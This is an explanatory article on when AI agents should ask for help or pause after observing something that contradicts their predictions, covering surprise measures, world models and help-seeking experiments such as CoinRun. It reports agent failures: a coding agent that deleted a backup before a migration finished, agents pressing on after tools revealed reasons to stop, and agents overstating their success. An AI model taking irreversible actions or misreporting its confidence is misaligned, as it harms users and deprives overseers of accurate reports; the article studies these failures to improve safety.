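# AI agents that ask or pause when observations conflict with their expectations

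## What an agent can do when it is surprised

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions and observing the results. Most current agents run on a large language model, and they can do things like edit a file, query a database or send an email. The agent expects a certain result from each action, and sometimes it gets a very different one. It can then ignore the mismatch, investigate it, stop, or ask a person. Researchers have studied this choice since the 1990s. It has become more urgent now that agents have access to live databases and bank accounts, where a wrong action may be impossible to undo.

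### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent's work as a loop: the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. The loop has a compact notation, which *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) gives for language-model agents. Call the task x. After t steps the agent has a record τₜ = ((a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ, oₜ)), a list of its actions, each with the observation that followed. It draws its next action from a policy π:

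aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | x, τₜ)

A policy is a rule that turns the task and the record into a probability for each possible action.

That formula has no term for a prediction. A language model can pick a sensible command without writing down a prediction of what the command will return. Describing surprise requires an added step, so that the agent predicts, acts, observes, and then updates both its picture of the situation and its plan. The part that predicts is the *world model*.

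A world model can be a separate component. The system in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) has one part that forecasts what an action will lead to and a separate actor that decides how to respond. A typical forecast is that moving a substance will fail and waste a step if the substance is not yet in a container. A simpler world model is a list of written assumptions. The agents in *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) write rules for acting and the assumptions those rules rely on, such as how fast things move, and a program checks every assumption at every step. Often, though, the world model is just the expectations a language model picked up in training, which are hard to inspect.

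A *conflict* is a strong mismatch between what an agent predicted and what it then observed. An agent's *trigger* is the signal it watches, together with the threshold at which it asks or pauses. Someone has to choose that threshold, and every choice has drawbacks. *Blind to What They Can Fix* counts an assumption as broken once observations contradict it at least three times in an episode and more often than they confirm it. This rule still raised an alarm in 21% of episodes of the video game Seaquest in which nothing had changed.

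Conflicts often come from *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets in use. Shift is a lasting condition of the agent's environment, while a conflict is an event that happens as the agent works, and either can occur without the other. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) notes that a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings may do badly on noisy ones and still be highly confident. In that case, there is shift but the system detects no conflict. A disk failure can cause a conflict without shift, on a server the agent knows well.

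### A test database full of orders

A developer tells a coding agent to clear the test database before the next round of tests. The agent expects a few hundred dummy rows, but when it opens the main table, it finds what look like customer orders, with delivery addresses and today's date.

Several explanations fit. The connection settings may point at the live shop. A colleague may have copied real orders into the test database, in which case deleting them is harmless unless the colleague is using them to debug something. Or the orders may be realistic fakes generated by a program. The agent's uncertainty here is *reducible* because more information would remove it. Suppose instead that the agent had guessed 300 dummy rows and found 412, because a script adds a random number every night. That uncertainty is *irreducible* because no investigation would improve the agent's guess for tomorrow,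 so asking about it would not help. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) bases a rule for asking on this distinction. The agent asks only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and to improve what it does next.

The agent could carry on, since the instruction was clear and many odd things in test environments turn out to be harmless. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, built 263 pairs of simulated tasks in which one version calls for action and a nearly identical one calls for restraint. In some of them, the reason for restraint appears only during the work. When agents failed to hold back on these tasks, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned the information that should have stopped them. This isn't an overall error rate, but it suggests that finding the evidence is seldom the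 hard part.

The easiest alternative is to think longer. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in agents' working environments and measured how often agents that came across one acted on it. They varied how much gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, reasoned before acting. On command-line tasks, the share rose from about 18% at the lowest reasoning setting to 46% at the highest. On everyday chores in simulated apps, it stayed near zero at every setting. Ignoring a solution is different from missing a warning, so these results apply only loosely here. However long it reasons, an agent also cannot work out which server it is connected to unless the answer is already in its record.

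The agent can still run a *read-only check*, which gathers information without changing anything. Here it might read the connection settings, query the server for its name, or watch whether new orders keep arriving. Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction among their simulated tools, with lookup tools that read, verify tools that test a condition, and commit tools that change something. Of their 541 tools, 365 only read or verify, so an agent can investigate a good deal before it changes anything. Amodei and colleagues illustrate the general point with someone who wants to learn about tigers and can "buy a tiger, or buy a book about tigers".

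A check cannot reveal whether the colleague still wants those copied orders. Anthropic likewise distinguishes gaps that an agent can fill by research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. To settle those questions, the agent has to *ask*, which means putting a question to a person and waiting for the answer before acting. In Anthropic's example, an agent is filing travel receipts when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent notices that it does not know the cap and asks whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. That question is arguably unnecessary, since reading a policy is a read-only check, although people do keep files on shared drives that they would not want an agent to open. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that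 makes it useful.

An agent can also *defer*, which is closely related to asking and means letting a person or another policy choose the action. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the agent can call on a trusted *mentor*, who demonstrates what they would do in its place. For example, a human doctor might oversee an AI surgeon and take over in difficult situations. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent hand over control entirely, so the agent must also decide when to take it back.

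Finally, the agent can *pause*, which means it stops acting, with or without asking a question. Pausing silently is a poor choice because it gives the user no signal to act on. In 17.8% of the runs that called for restraint, the agents tested by Liu and colleagues held back from the harmful action but never clearly refused or asked anything. Stopping can also be unsafe. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a coding agent that deleted the backup before a database migration had finished copying the data. When the migration failed, there was no way to roll back, and pausing after the deletion would not have changed that. The agent with the test database can pause more safely because it has deleted nothing yet and the rows will still be there in an hour.

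### Missing instructions, low confidence and conflict

An agent may have an underspecified task, doubt its own answer, or observe something that contradicts its prediction. These are separate conditions, but people often treat them as one, probably because asking a question can address any of them.

An *underspecified task* is one whose instructions leave out something needed to do it as intended. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) makes the definition depend on context, so a task is underspecified if the request and everything else the agent has to go on don't together determine which actions the user wants. The same request can therefore be underspecified in some contexts but not others. Low confidence, by contrast, is a state of the agent. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) represents the two separately.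 Each task has a label z, equal to 1 if the goal is underspecified, while the agent reports its own uncertainty at each step as a list of numbers sₜ between 0 and 1. A conflict is a gap between a prediction and the observation oₜ, which comes from the environment, and this gap may not be reflected in either z or sₜ.

A task can be underspecified even when the agent is confident and sees nothing that conflicts with its expectations. In the database example, suppose the agent finds exactly the dummy rows it expected. "Clear" could still mean deleting the rows or deleting the tables that hold them. An agent that has settled on one reading will go ahead, the command will succeed, and nothing it sees will contradict that reading, but the developer may still be annoyed.

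Suppose the developer told the agent to delete the rows but keep the tables, and the rows contain only dummy data. The agent may still be unsure which of two suitable commands this database system handles better. Its confidence is low even though the instruction is complete and nothing about the situation is odd. Checking the manual would settle the question, which doesn't matter if both commands work equally well.

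The dangerous case is when the developer named the server and the table, the agent has no doubt about the right command, and the table is full of orders. An agent that pauses only when it is unsure of its next action could run the command anyway. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem in CoinRun, a platform game in which the player has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training, but could be anywhere in the test. Trinh and colleagues had the agent call for help whenever it was unsure of its next move. It rarely did so when it met the coin in the middle of a level, even though the coin's position was the one stark difference from training. It would jump over the coin, run on to the far right wall, and mostly call for help there.

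CoinRun is an imperfect example because the agent had no explicit world model, and the experiments suggested that its internal state did not represent the coin at all. The agent computed no expectation that the misplaced coin could contradict, even though an onlooker would see a contradiction on the screen. Still, a designer who relied on the agent's uncertainty to detect the misplaced coin would have detected it late.

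One condition can also lead to another. "Clear the test database" was a complete instruction until the orders appeared, but after that it no longer made clear what the developer wanted. *LHAW* (2026), which removes details from long tasks to see how agents cope, covers only missing information. It deliberately leaves out ambiguity that comes from conflicting context, but acknowledges that agents in real use have to deal with that too. Conflicting context may be the harder problem. Liu and colleagues scored an agent as correct on a pair only if it both acted when it should and held back when it should. Averaged over 17 models, agents got 67% of pairs right where the obstacle was a missing tool and 28% where pieces of evidence conflicted, the lowest of the eight categories.

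### Early work

The idea of a learning program that calls for help goes back at least to Clouse's 1996 doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards and estimates how much future reward each action will bring. This estimate is called a Q-value. Clouse's learner could ask a teacher which action to take next. It asked when its Q-values for the available actions were close together, which Clouse took to mean that it did not know what to do. This trigger is based only on low confidence, and it also fires when several actions are equally good.

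In 2007 Chernova and Veloso proposed a different measure, the distance between the present situation and the nearest one the learner has already visited. This is closer to detecting a conflict because it measures how unfamiliar the situation is rather than how unsure the learner is about what to do. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) tested both rules on a learner playing Pac-Man. Each beat having no advice, and neither was significantly better than the other. Both did clearly worse than a teacher that watched constantly and stepped in when a mistake would have serious consequences. After 200 games with that teacher the learner averaged about 3,056 points, against 2,688 under the next best rule. Amir and colleagues attributed the gap to the learner's poor estimates, since a beginner is a bad judge of which moments matter. Constant watching,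 however, takes far more of a person's attention.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) groups Clouse's work with another branch of this work that includes DAgger. This 2011 method trains a program on the choices an expert makes in situations the program itself reaches.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought the problem to a wider audience in 2016. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot that might use harsh cleaning materials because it was trained on factory floors, or wash an office pet with soap because it has never seen a pet before. Amodei and colleagues wanted such a system to perform well often and to know when it was performing badly. They listed several things it might do in unfamiliar conditions. It could ask people for help, although it may not know what to ask or have time to wait for an answer. It could also fall back on a cautious policy, move closer to a speaker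 it cannot hear, or try a risky chemical reaction in a controlled setting first. They also warned that a safety check that relies on a trained system can fail silently in the same unfamiliar conditions it is meant to detect. At the time, they called the question of how to respond "mostly unexplored".

Plaut and colleagues later argued that where mistakes are permanent, an agent should recognise that a situation is unfamiliar and get help before it tries anything. Most learning theory assumes that a program can make up for any mistake by doing well afterwards, but a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well from then on.

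Research on curiosity also uses surprise as a signal, but it developed separately. It rewards a learning program for encountering what it cannot yet predict, so the program seeks out surprises. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) connects the two lines of work by describing an idealised learner that leaves exploration to a mentor. The mentor can be far from optimal, but must be someone whose experiments are safe to learn from, such as a pilot for flying or a surgeon for surgery.

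## How an agent measures conflict between prediction and observation

An agent must turn a mismatch between prediction and observation into a signal before it can react to it. Researchers have proposed many formulas for this signal, which differ in what they count as surprising. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 of them. In its example, someone who opens the curtains on a snowy street after a forecast of sun may be surprised because the prediction was wrong, or because they now have to trust the forecast less. An agent needs to distinguish these two kinds of surprise, since it can be badly wrong about an observation and still have nothing to learn from it.

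### Surprisal and Bayesian surprise

*Surprisal* is the simplest measure. It takes the probability p(o) that the agent gave to an observation o and returns minus its logarithm:

surprisal = −log₂ p(o)

With a base-2 logarithm, the result is in bits. An observation with a probability of one half measures 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit.

Take the agent that found customer orders in what should have been a test database. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.99 for "test" and 0.01 for "production", meaning the live shop. It also estimates that it would see such orders with probability 0.01 in a test database and 0.8 in production. The overall probability of the observation is then

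p(o) = 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.0179

which gives a surprisal of about 5.8 bits. By Bayes' rule, the new belief in "production" is that hypothesis's share of the total:

P(production | o) = (0.01 × 0.8) / 0.0179 ≈ 0.447

A single look at the table raises the probability of "production" from 1% to almost 45%. "Test" is still more likely, but few developers would want an agent to delete the rows with that much risk of being wrong.

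*Bayesian surprise* measures how far the belief moved. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, which appeared in 2005, define it as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the new beliefs from the old. For each hypothesis M, the agent takes the logarithm of the new probability over the old one, then averages these using the new probabilities as weights:

Bayesian surprise = Σ P(M | o) log₂ [P(M | o) / P(M)]

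In the example this is 0.447 × log₂(0.447/0.01) + 0.553 × log₂(0.553/0.99), or about 2.0 bits. Itti and Baldi call the unit a "wow".

Every roll of a fair 1,000-sided die has a surprisal of about 10 bits, because each face has a probability of 1 in 1,000. But the Bayesian surprise is zero for someone who knows the die is fair, because no roll teaches them anything about it. An agent that paused at 5 bits of surprisal would pause at every roll, and would rank each one above the customer orders. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* retells a similar example from Itti and Baldi, television static, as the "snow-screen paradox". Static is surprising when it first appears, but the viewer soon concludes that the set is showing static. After that, each new frame is still a very improbable pattern of pixels, but it doesn't change the viewer's beliefs.

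Agents that read databases constantly see improbable data that shouldn't change their beliefs. Any particular delivery address is improbable, whether a customer typed it or a program made it up. If an address has a probability of one in a million under both hypotheses, it has about 20 bits of surprisal but doesn't change the agent's belief that the database is in production. Itti and Baldi warn that an outlier detector would focus on such useless observations. They also tested a simple version of their own measure on eight people watching video clips. About 72% of the viewers' gaze shifts went to places that were more surprising than average, and the measure predicted gaze better than the five alternatives tested.

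Bayesian surprise has the opposite weakness. It stays low when an agent is confident, because the agent's beliefs hardly change. Suppose the agent had initially given "production" a probability of only 0.001, perhaps because hundreds of earlier jobs all went to the test server. The surprisal of the same orders rises to 6.5 bits, but the Bayesian surprise drops to about 0.4 bits and the probability of "production" reaches only 7%. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, describe such an agent as increasingly "stubborn". Their example is the J particle, which had an unusually long lifetime for its class. A single sighting would barely have changed physicists' beliefs about particle lifetimes, although the particle was a major discovery.

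One correction, Bayes factor surprise, divides the probability that a naive observer would have given the observation by the probability the agent gave it. If the naive observer considers "test" and "production" equally likely, the ratio is 0.405/0.0179, or about 23. For the more confident agent it is about 38, so greater confidence now produces a higher surprise score. However, someone has to choose the naive observer's beliefs, and Wang and colleagues regard that choice as an unsolved problem.

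Surprise can also decrease as the danger increases. Suppose the first agent keeps watching and sees new orders arriving. The probability of seeing this is 0.9 in production and 0.05 in a test database, so the agent's belief in "production" rises from 45% to 94%. But the observation has a surprisal of only 1.2 bits and a Bayesian surprise of 0.8 bits, both well below the values from the first look, because the agent already half expected it. An agent therefore needs to track the belief itself as well as how fast it is changing.

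These numbers depend on estimates that may be poor. If one test database in ten held realistic orders, instead of one in a hundred, the first look would have raised the agent's belief in "production" to only about 7%. The agent also has to think of the right hypotheses. Here "test" covers both realistic fakes and real orders that a colleague copied over, so the agent cannot use this calculation to tell them apart.

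### Prediction error and known noise

Many world models output a single prediction, such as a row count or an image, without a probability for every alternative. The natural measure is then the *prediction error*, often the squared difference between the prediction ô and the observation o. When the system predicts an image and compares it with the real one pixel by pixel, engineers usually call this reconstruction error. The trouble with a raw error is that its size means little until the agent knows how large its errors usually are. If they follow a bell curve with typical size σ, the link to surprisal is exact:

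−log p(o) = (o − ô)² / 2σ² + constant

The agent in the earlier example expected 300 dummy rows and found 412. If a nightly script makes the count vary by about 100, the surprisal is 0.9 bits higher than if the guess had been exactly right. If the count normally varies by about 10, the same error adds 90 bits.

Yu and Dayan (2005) distinguish two causes of prediction errors in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*. *Expected uncertainty* comes from the known unreliability of a familiar situation, such as the usual rate of wrong weather forecasts. *Unexpected uncertainty* arises when the situation has changed, as when El Niño makes the forecasts much worse than usual.

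They worked out how the two interact in a task with coloured arrows. One colour predicts where a light will appear, though not perfectly, and the experimenter can change which colour matters without warning. The learner keeps two estimates: a, how often the right arrow misleads, and u, its doubt that it is still following the right arrow. It should conclude that the colour has changed when

u > a / (0.5 + a)

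The same error counts for less where errors are common. For example, a doubt of 2% is enough if the right arrow misleads 1% of the time, but the doubt has to reach 37.5% if the arrow misleads 30% of the time.

Yu and Dayan proposed that the brain signals expected uncertainty (a) through acetylcholine and unexpected uncertainty (u) through norepinephrine, and they simulated low levels of each. With half the acetylcholine, the learner underestimated the noise and kept inferring changes that had not happened. With half the norepinephrine, it kept following the old arrow after the predictive colour had changed. *How uncertain are you?* measured people's pupils while they learned rules that later reversed. Even these healthy learners had more trouble detecting real changes when known noise was high. An agent that has learned to ignore odd results from an unreliable tool would presumably also have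 trouble detecting real changes.

The distinction between expected and unexpected uncertainty differs from the one between reducible and irreducible uncertainty, and Yu and Dayan acknowledge that their expected uncertainty includes some of each of the latter two. They also concede that the boundary between expected and unexpected is blurred, since a learner with a richer model can come to expect changes that it previously did not.

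### Disagreement and distance

An agent can also train several predictors and check whether they agree. A method called query by committee, which Wang and colleagues use as one of their baselines, includes the largest gap between any two members' predictions for a situation x:

disagreement(x) = max ‖f(x) − f′(x)‖, over all pairs f, f′ in the committee

Disagreement among predictors can be measured without an observation, so the agent can compute it before acting. It also works well when outcomes are purely random. Well-trained predictors of the nightly row count would all settle on the same average, so their disagreement would stay low however much the count varied. But predictors that learned from the same data can share a mistake. Five copies of the database agent, all with the same instruction, would all expect dummy rows and show no disagreement until one of them opened the table.

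Some detectors use an ensemble without measuring disagreement among its members. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) describes one called RIQN. For each feature of the observation, RIQN averages the distance between the ensemble's predictions and what happened, and it accumulates the deviations over time. Its threshold and drift allowance need tuning for each environment, which requires some prior idea of how large the anomalies will be.

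The last common measure is the distance from the training data, as in Chernova and Veloso's early rule for asking a teacher:

distance(x) = min ‖x − xᵢ‖, over all training examples xᵢ

The measured distance depends heavily on how the designer describes a situation. A table of real orders is very close to a table of dummy orders if the description covers only column names, and further away if it includes the dates. A prediction far from the data can still be correct. For example, a program that has learned the last digits of the numbers up to 30 can also give the right last digit for 87.

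### Mutual information surprise

Wang and colleagues built a test from almost exactly that example. In August 2025 they proposed a measure that ignores single observations and checks whether a system is still learning at the expected rate. It relies on *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing an input x reduces uncertainty about the output y:

I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y | x)

H is entropy, or average surprisal. If y is always the last digit of x, knowing x removes all uncertainty about y. If y is a random digit, knowing x removes none. The system estimates I from its first n observations, estimates it again after m more, and takes the difference as the *mutual information surprise*. It raises an alarm when the difference leaves this band:

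log((n + m)/n) ± √(2m log(2/ρ)) × log(n + m)/(n + m)

Under the authors' assumptions, the difference stays inside the band with probability at least 1 − ρ if the true mutual information has not changed. The authors adjust the centre of the band when observations far outnumber possible outputs, as in their tests. A drop below the band suggests that learning has stalled or noise has increased, while a rise above it suggests less noise, a new discovery or excessive exploration.

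The tests used the rule y = x mod 10, which gives the last digit of a whole number. Most began with 100 correct examples between 0 and 30, followed by new data of six kinds.

| New data | What changed | Mutual information surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs from 30 to 100 | Only the range of inputs | Stayed inside the band |
| The pair (7, 7), repeated 100 times | The system stopped exploring | Fell below |
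| Inputs from 30 to 100 with random digits as outputs | Noise replaced the rule | Fell below |
| Inputs from 30 to 500, each far from all earlier ones | Exploration became aggressive | Rose above |
| Correct outputs after 100 examples with random ones | The noise disappeared | Rose above |
| Inputs above 30 with 10 subtracted from each output | A new rule applied there | Rose above |

Surprisal and Bayesian surprise, computed one observation at a time, mostly fluctuated erratically on the same data and had no obvious threshold. However, each test reproduced a cause that Wang and colleagues had already built into their interpretation of their measure, so the results mainly show that the measure works as designed. It also measures something different from what a cautious agent needs to know. It raised an alarm both when one input was repeated and when the inputs jumped between distant values,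 although the rule never changed.

In a second, more persuasive experiment, the system had to estimate a simulated pollution map that kept changing, with a new source every 50 time steps and ten readings per step. Wang and colleagues took four existing methods for choosing where to take readings and used their measure to adjust each one, either by changing how much it explored or by separating old data from new. This cut the average error by 24% to 76%. Even with 25 readings per step, the original methods did worse than the adjusted ones. Another method in the comparison discarded all earlier data whenever the summed surprisal passed a fixed limit, equivalent to a combined probability of 0.1. It did far worse than making no adjustment because it crossed the limit constantly, which takes only eleven unremarkable observations with a probability of 0.8 each.

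Mutual information surprise requires at least two new observations, because a single one could be either informative or an error. It suits a system that takes thousands of easily obtained readings, but an agent that has just opened a table full of orders has to decide what to do after one look.

### A world model's surprise and faulty sensors

A learned world model can compute a score at every step. DreamerV2, a world model for agents that play games or control simulated robots, makes two estimates of the hidden state zₜ of its environment. One uses only the history hₜ, and the other also uses the current image xₜ. The score is the divergence between them:

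KL[p(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)]

This is Bayesian surprise about the present state of the world. Training pushes it towards zero in familiar scenes, but someone still has to decide how much is too much. Zollicoffer and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by deriving one from the model itself. They replace the history with an empty one, h₀, and flag an observation when the score exceeds

KL[p(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | h₀)] − KL[p(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | h₀, xₜ)]

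This limit measures how much the image helps the model when it has no history to go on. A familiar image helps a lot and keeps the limit high, but a strange one helps little or misleads the model, so the limit falls as the score rises. In tests that included lava appearing in a grid world and cars turning invisible in the Atari game Freeway, the method had an advantage over RIQN and standard novelty detectors. It depends on good training, since a model that has only begun to learn flags everything.

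*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, December 2025) used the same kind of score to decide which sensors an agent should ignore. The agent ran on DreamerV3, the successor model. When some sensors produced unusually high surprise, the agent looked for the subset of sensors with the lowest score and used only those sensors to choose its action. During training, the researchers switched sensors off at random so that a missing sensor would not itself cause surprise. A shortcut that avoided trying every subset performed about as well as the full search.

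The agent was tested in CARLA, a city driving simulator, and in Safety-Gymnasium, where simulated robots have to reach goals while avoiding collisions and other hazards. Its sensors were corrupted with random noise, glare, blocked views, jitter and delayed frames, and it was never told what had failed. It was compared with an ordinary agent, one trained on noisy images, and one trained with missing sensors but unable to choose which to drop. In CARLA, where up to five sensors failed, the ordinary agent's score often fell to around zero or below, while the agent that selected its sensors lost much less. Delayed frames hurt every agent's performance, perhaps because an outdated image of a road still looks normal.

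An agent with only one sensor cannot switch to another, so the researchers measured reconstruction error and had the agent reject any image whose error was more than five standard deviations above normal. The agent then steered by the world model's predictions until a usable image arrived. This approach scored best under all five kinds of corruption in the four-lane driving task. It also raised an average quality score for Cosmos, a model that generates video, from 0.755 to 0.810 when the input video was corrupted.

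The results are good evidence that a world model's surprise can identify a broken sensor. In the multi-sensor tests, though, at least one sensor always worked, and the surprises came from faults that the researchers had added to the sensors. The method picks the inputs that best match what the agent expected. If something unexpected were on the road, the agent might drop the sensors that showed it clearly. The database agent would make the same mistake if it dismissed the orders as a display error.

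### What language-model agents use instead

A language-model agent usually has no component that outputs probabilities for what a tool will return. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that an agent must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, which rules out scores based only on the model's own text. *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (Hashash, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) similarly objects that the router in OpenAI's GPT-5, which decides when a query gets extra reasoning, resembles a prediction-error signal but is not based on a grounded world model.

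The closest substitute is for the agent, or a second model, to write down what a command should return and for a program to compare this with the result. *MLE-World* (2026) trains a language model to predict the terminal output of machine-learning code before anyone runs it. Its agreement with the real output was 59.4%, rising to 62.8% when the model also had to predict three structured fields. At that level, a mismatch will often be the predictor's mistake. The training data included failed runs because a predictor that has seen only clean runs is least accurate on buggy code, where the prediction matters most.

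Written predictions are still better than waiting for the agent to react. The agents tested by Engländer and colleagues often ignored even complete solutions planted in their environments, so an agent's lack of reaction doesn't mean that nothing unexpected appeared.

Token probabilities are cheaper to obtain. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives the two usual scores. One is the average surprisal of the n tokens the model produced, and the other is the entropy of its distribution over the next token v:

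average surprisal = −(1/n) Σ log p(oₜ | earlier tokens)

entropy = −Σ p(v | earlier tokens) log p(v | earlier tokens)

Neither score is the probability that the agent is correct. A model can be fluent and wrong, or unsure only about which of two synonyms to use. *TRACER* (2026) notes that averaging over a whole message dilutes the signal because function words and formatting are easy to predict, so it filters them out before scoring. Both scores also measure the agent's own output, so they can stay low while the agent confidently writes a command that deletes the wrong table.

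A model's internal state also reflects how unlikely the text returned by its tools is. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found an internal representation of how improbable the latest input token was, given the model's earlier predictions. Changing that representation changed the entropy of the model's output. This could become a conflict signal, but output entropy is hard to interpret by itself because it also depends on who wrote the text. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, median entropy was 0.02 nats on the model's own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The model doesn't write its tools' output, so higher entropy after reading it may not mean that anything is wrong. Surprisal can also be high when nothing is wrong, as it is for every line in a list of addresses and every roll of a 1,000-sided die.

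The remaining option is to have the agent report its own confidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents review another agent's code changes for 100 software tasks and estimate the chance that each change had solved its task. Both agents used the same model. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but the actual success rate was 35%. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. These models date from around the start of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

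Overconfident estimates would be easy to correct if they ranked tasks properly. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* also found its agents overconfident, but describes their scores as useful for ranking. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, reviewers given one successful change and one failed one rated the successful one higher only 51% to 58% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Agents that judged work in progress became less confident as it went on in 71% of cases for GPT and 97% for Claude. But their confidence fell about as much when the work was going to succeed as when it was going to fail, so a trigger based on falling confidence would interrupt both.

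Telling the reviewers to look for bugs reduced the calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success, by 28% for GPT and 35% for Claude. With GPT, the prompt lowered all the estimates by about the same amount, and correcting the estimates statistically afterwards worked much better. With Claude and Gemini, the prompt lowered the estimates more for failed changes than for successful ones, although the sample was too small to be sure.

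*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains the agent to give better estimates. At each step t the agent reports a confidence cₜ, which should match the probability that the whole task will eventually succeed (Y = 1), given the history hₜ so far:

cₜ ≈ P(Y = 1 | hₜ)

The final outcome is a clear training target, whereas many different actions can be reasonable at any one step. But an agent's confidence that it will succeed doesn't measure whether its observations match its expectations. If success means that the table ends up empty, the database agent could correctly report a 99% chance of success just before deleting the customers' orders.

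## How conflicts go unnoticed or are worked around

An agent can have a good formula for measuring surprise and still never ask anyone about what surprised it. It may have no internal representation of what changed, so the formula can't register the change. It may receive the surprising observation and carry on with its plan. Or it may recognise that something is wrong and treat it as an obstacle to work around. Controlled experiments cover the first two failures fairly well, but evidence for the third comes mainly from a victim's account of an accident and from AI companies' published reports on their own models.

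### Missing the change altogether

In 2024, Trinh and colleagues trained a "weak agent" on CoinRun levels with the coin at the far right, then tested it on levels with the coin in random places. The player gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for any other ending, such as hitting a monster or running out of time. They trained a second agent, the "expert", directly on the test levels to stand in for a human mentor. Whenever the weak agent asked for help, the expert chose the action for that step. Each experiment covered 1,000 randomly generated levels.

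Trinh and colleagues did not penalize the agent for asking, because the value of a supervisor's time differs so much between applications. An agent could then score well by asking constantly, so they compared triggers by how often the agent reached the coin when asking on the same share of steps.

One group of triggers used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. The agent asked when its most likely action had a low probability, when the action it had picked had a low probability, or when the entropy of the action distribution was high. Two other versions used the raw scores that the network converts into those probabilities. The thresholds came from the training levels. For instance, the agent might ask whenever its highest action probability fell within the lowest 20% of those seen in training.

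With that threshold, the agent asked on about 20% of steps in the test levels, as it had in training. This is a bad sign, because the agent would have asked more often if the misplaced coins had made it less confident overall.

With each of the five triggers, the agent still reached the coin more often than it did alone, even when it asked very rarely, and no trigger was significantly better than the others. But most requests came too late, at the far right wall, probably because the agent became unsure only when the level didn't end where levels had always ended. The database agent would also ask too late if it became unsure only after the delete command reported an unexpected number of rows.

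Trinh and colleagues then tried triggers based on the agent's observations, using Deep-SVDD. This method trains a neural network to map familiar observations into the smallest possible sphere, then scores new ones by their distance from its centre. On raw screen images, it barely improved on the earlier triggers, possibly because a coin takes up so few pixels compared with the scenery and monsters. It worked clearly better on the weak agent's internal representation of the screen, taken from the second-to-last layer of its network.

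An agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step, did significantly better than the triggers based on actions and about as well as those based on observations. This is probably because it gets advice early. An agent that asks at random on 20% of steps has a 99% chance of getting expert advice at least once in its first 20 steps, so the expert can steer it towards the coin before it goes wrong. The better Deep-SVDD trigger also spread its requests over the whole level, and the researchers found no link between those requests and a coin in the middle, so it may have done well for the same reason.

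To see how much better a trigger could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies directly on the test levels. Designers can rarely do this in practice because they don't have access to the unfamiliar situations in advance. At each step, the policies chose between the weak agent's action and the expert's. One policy received the screen image, while the other received only the weak agent's internal representation of it. Both did far better than every other method and even beat the expert playing alone, presumably because the weak agent and the expert were good at different things.

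The two policies learned to ask in different places. The policy with the screen image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy with the internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. This second policy tended to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay and the weak agent might otherwise jump over it.

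The second policy was rewarded for finding coins, but it learned to ask near ledges instead. This is the main evidence that the weak agent's internal state did not represent the coin. During training, running right had always led to the reward, so the weak agent did not need to encode the coin separately. A trigger computed from the agent's internal state cannot respond to something missing from that state, whatever formula it uses. The evidence is indirect, because asking near ledges worked so well that the second policy may have gained little from learning to detect a faint trace of the coin. Training a simple classifier to locate the coin from the internal state alone would be a more direct test.

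This was an early result from one game and one training method, and it may not carry over well to language models, which learn from very varied text and represent much that no particular task rewards. A database agent would register that it was reading delivery addresses, but it would be as unaware as the CoinRun agent of anything it never looked up, such as the name of the server. For any agent, it is useful to compare the trigger for asking with random requests made at the same rate. If the trigger does no better, it may still be helping, but there is no evidence that it detects anything.

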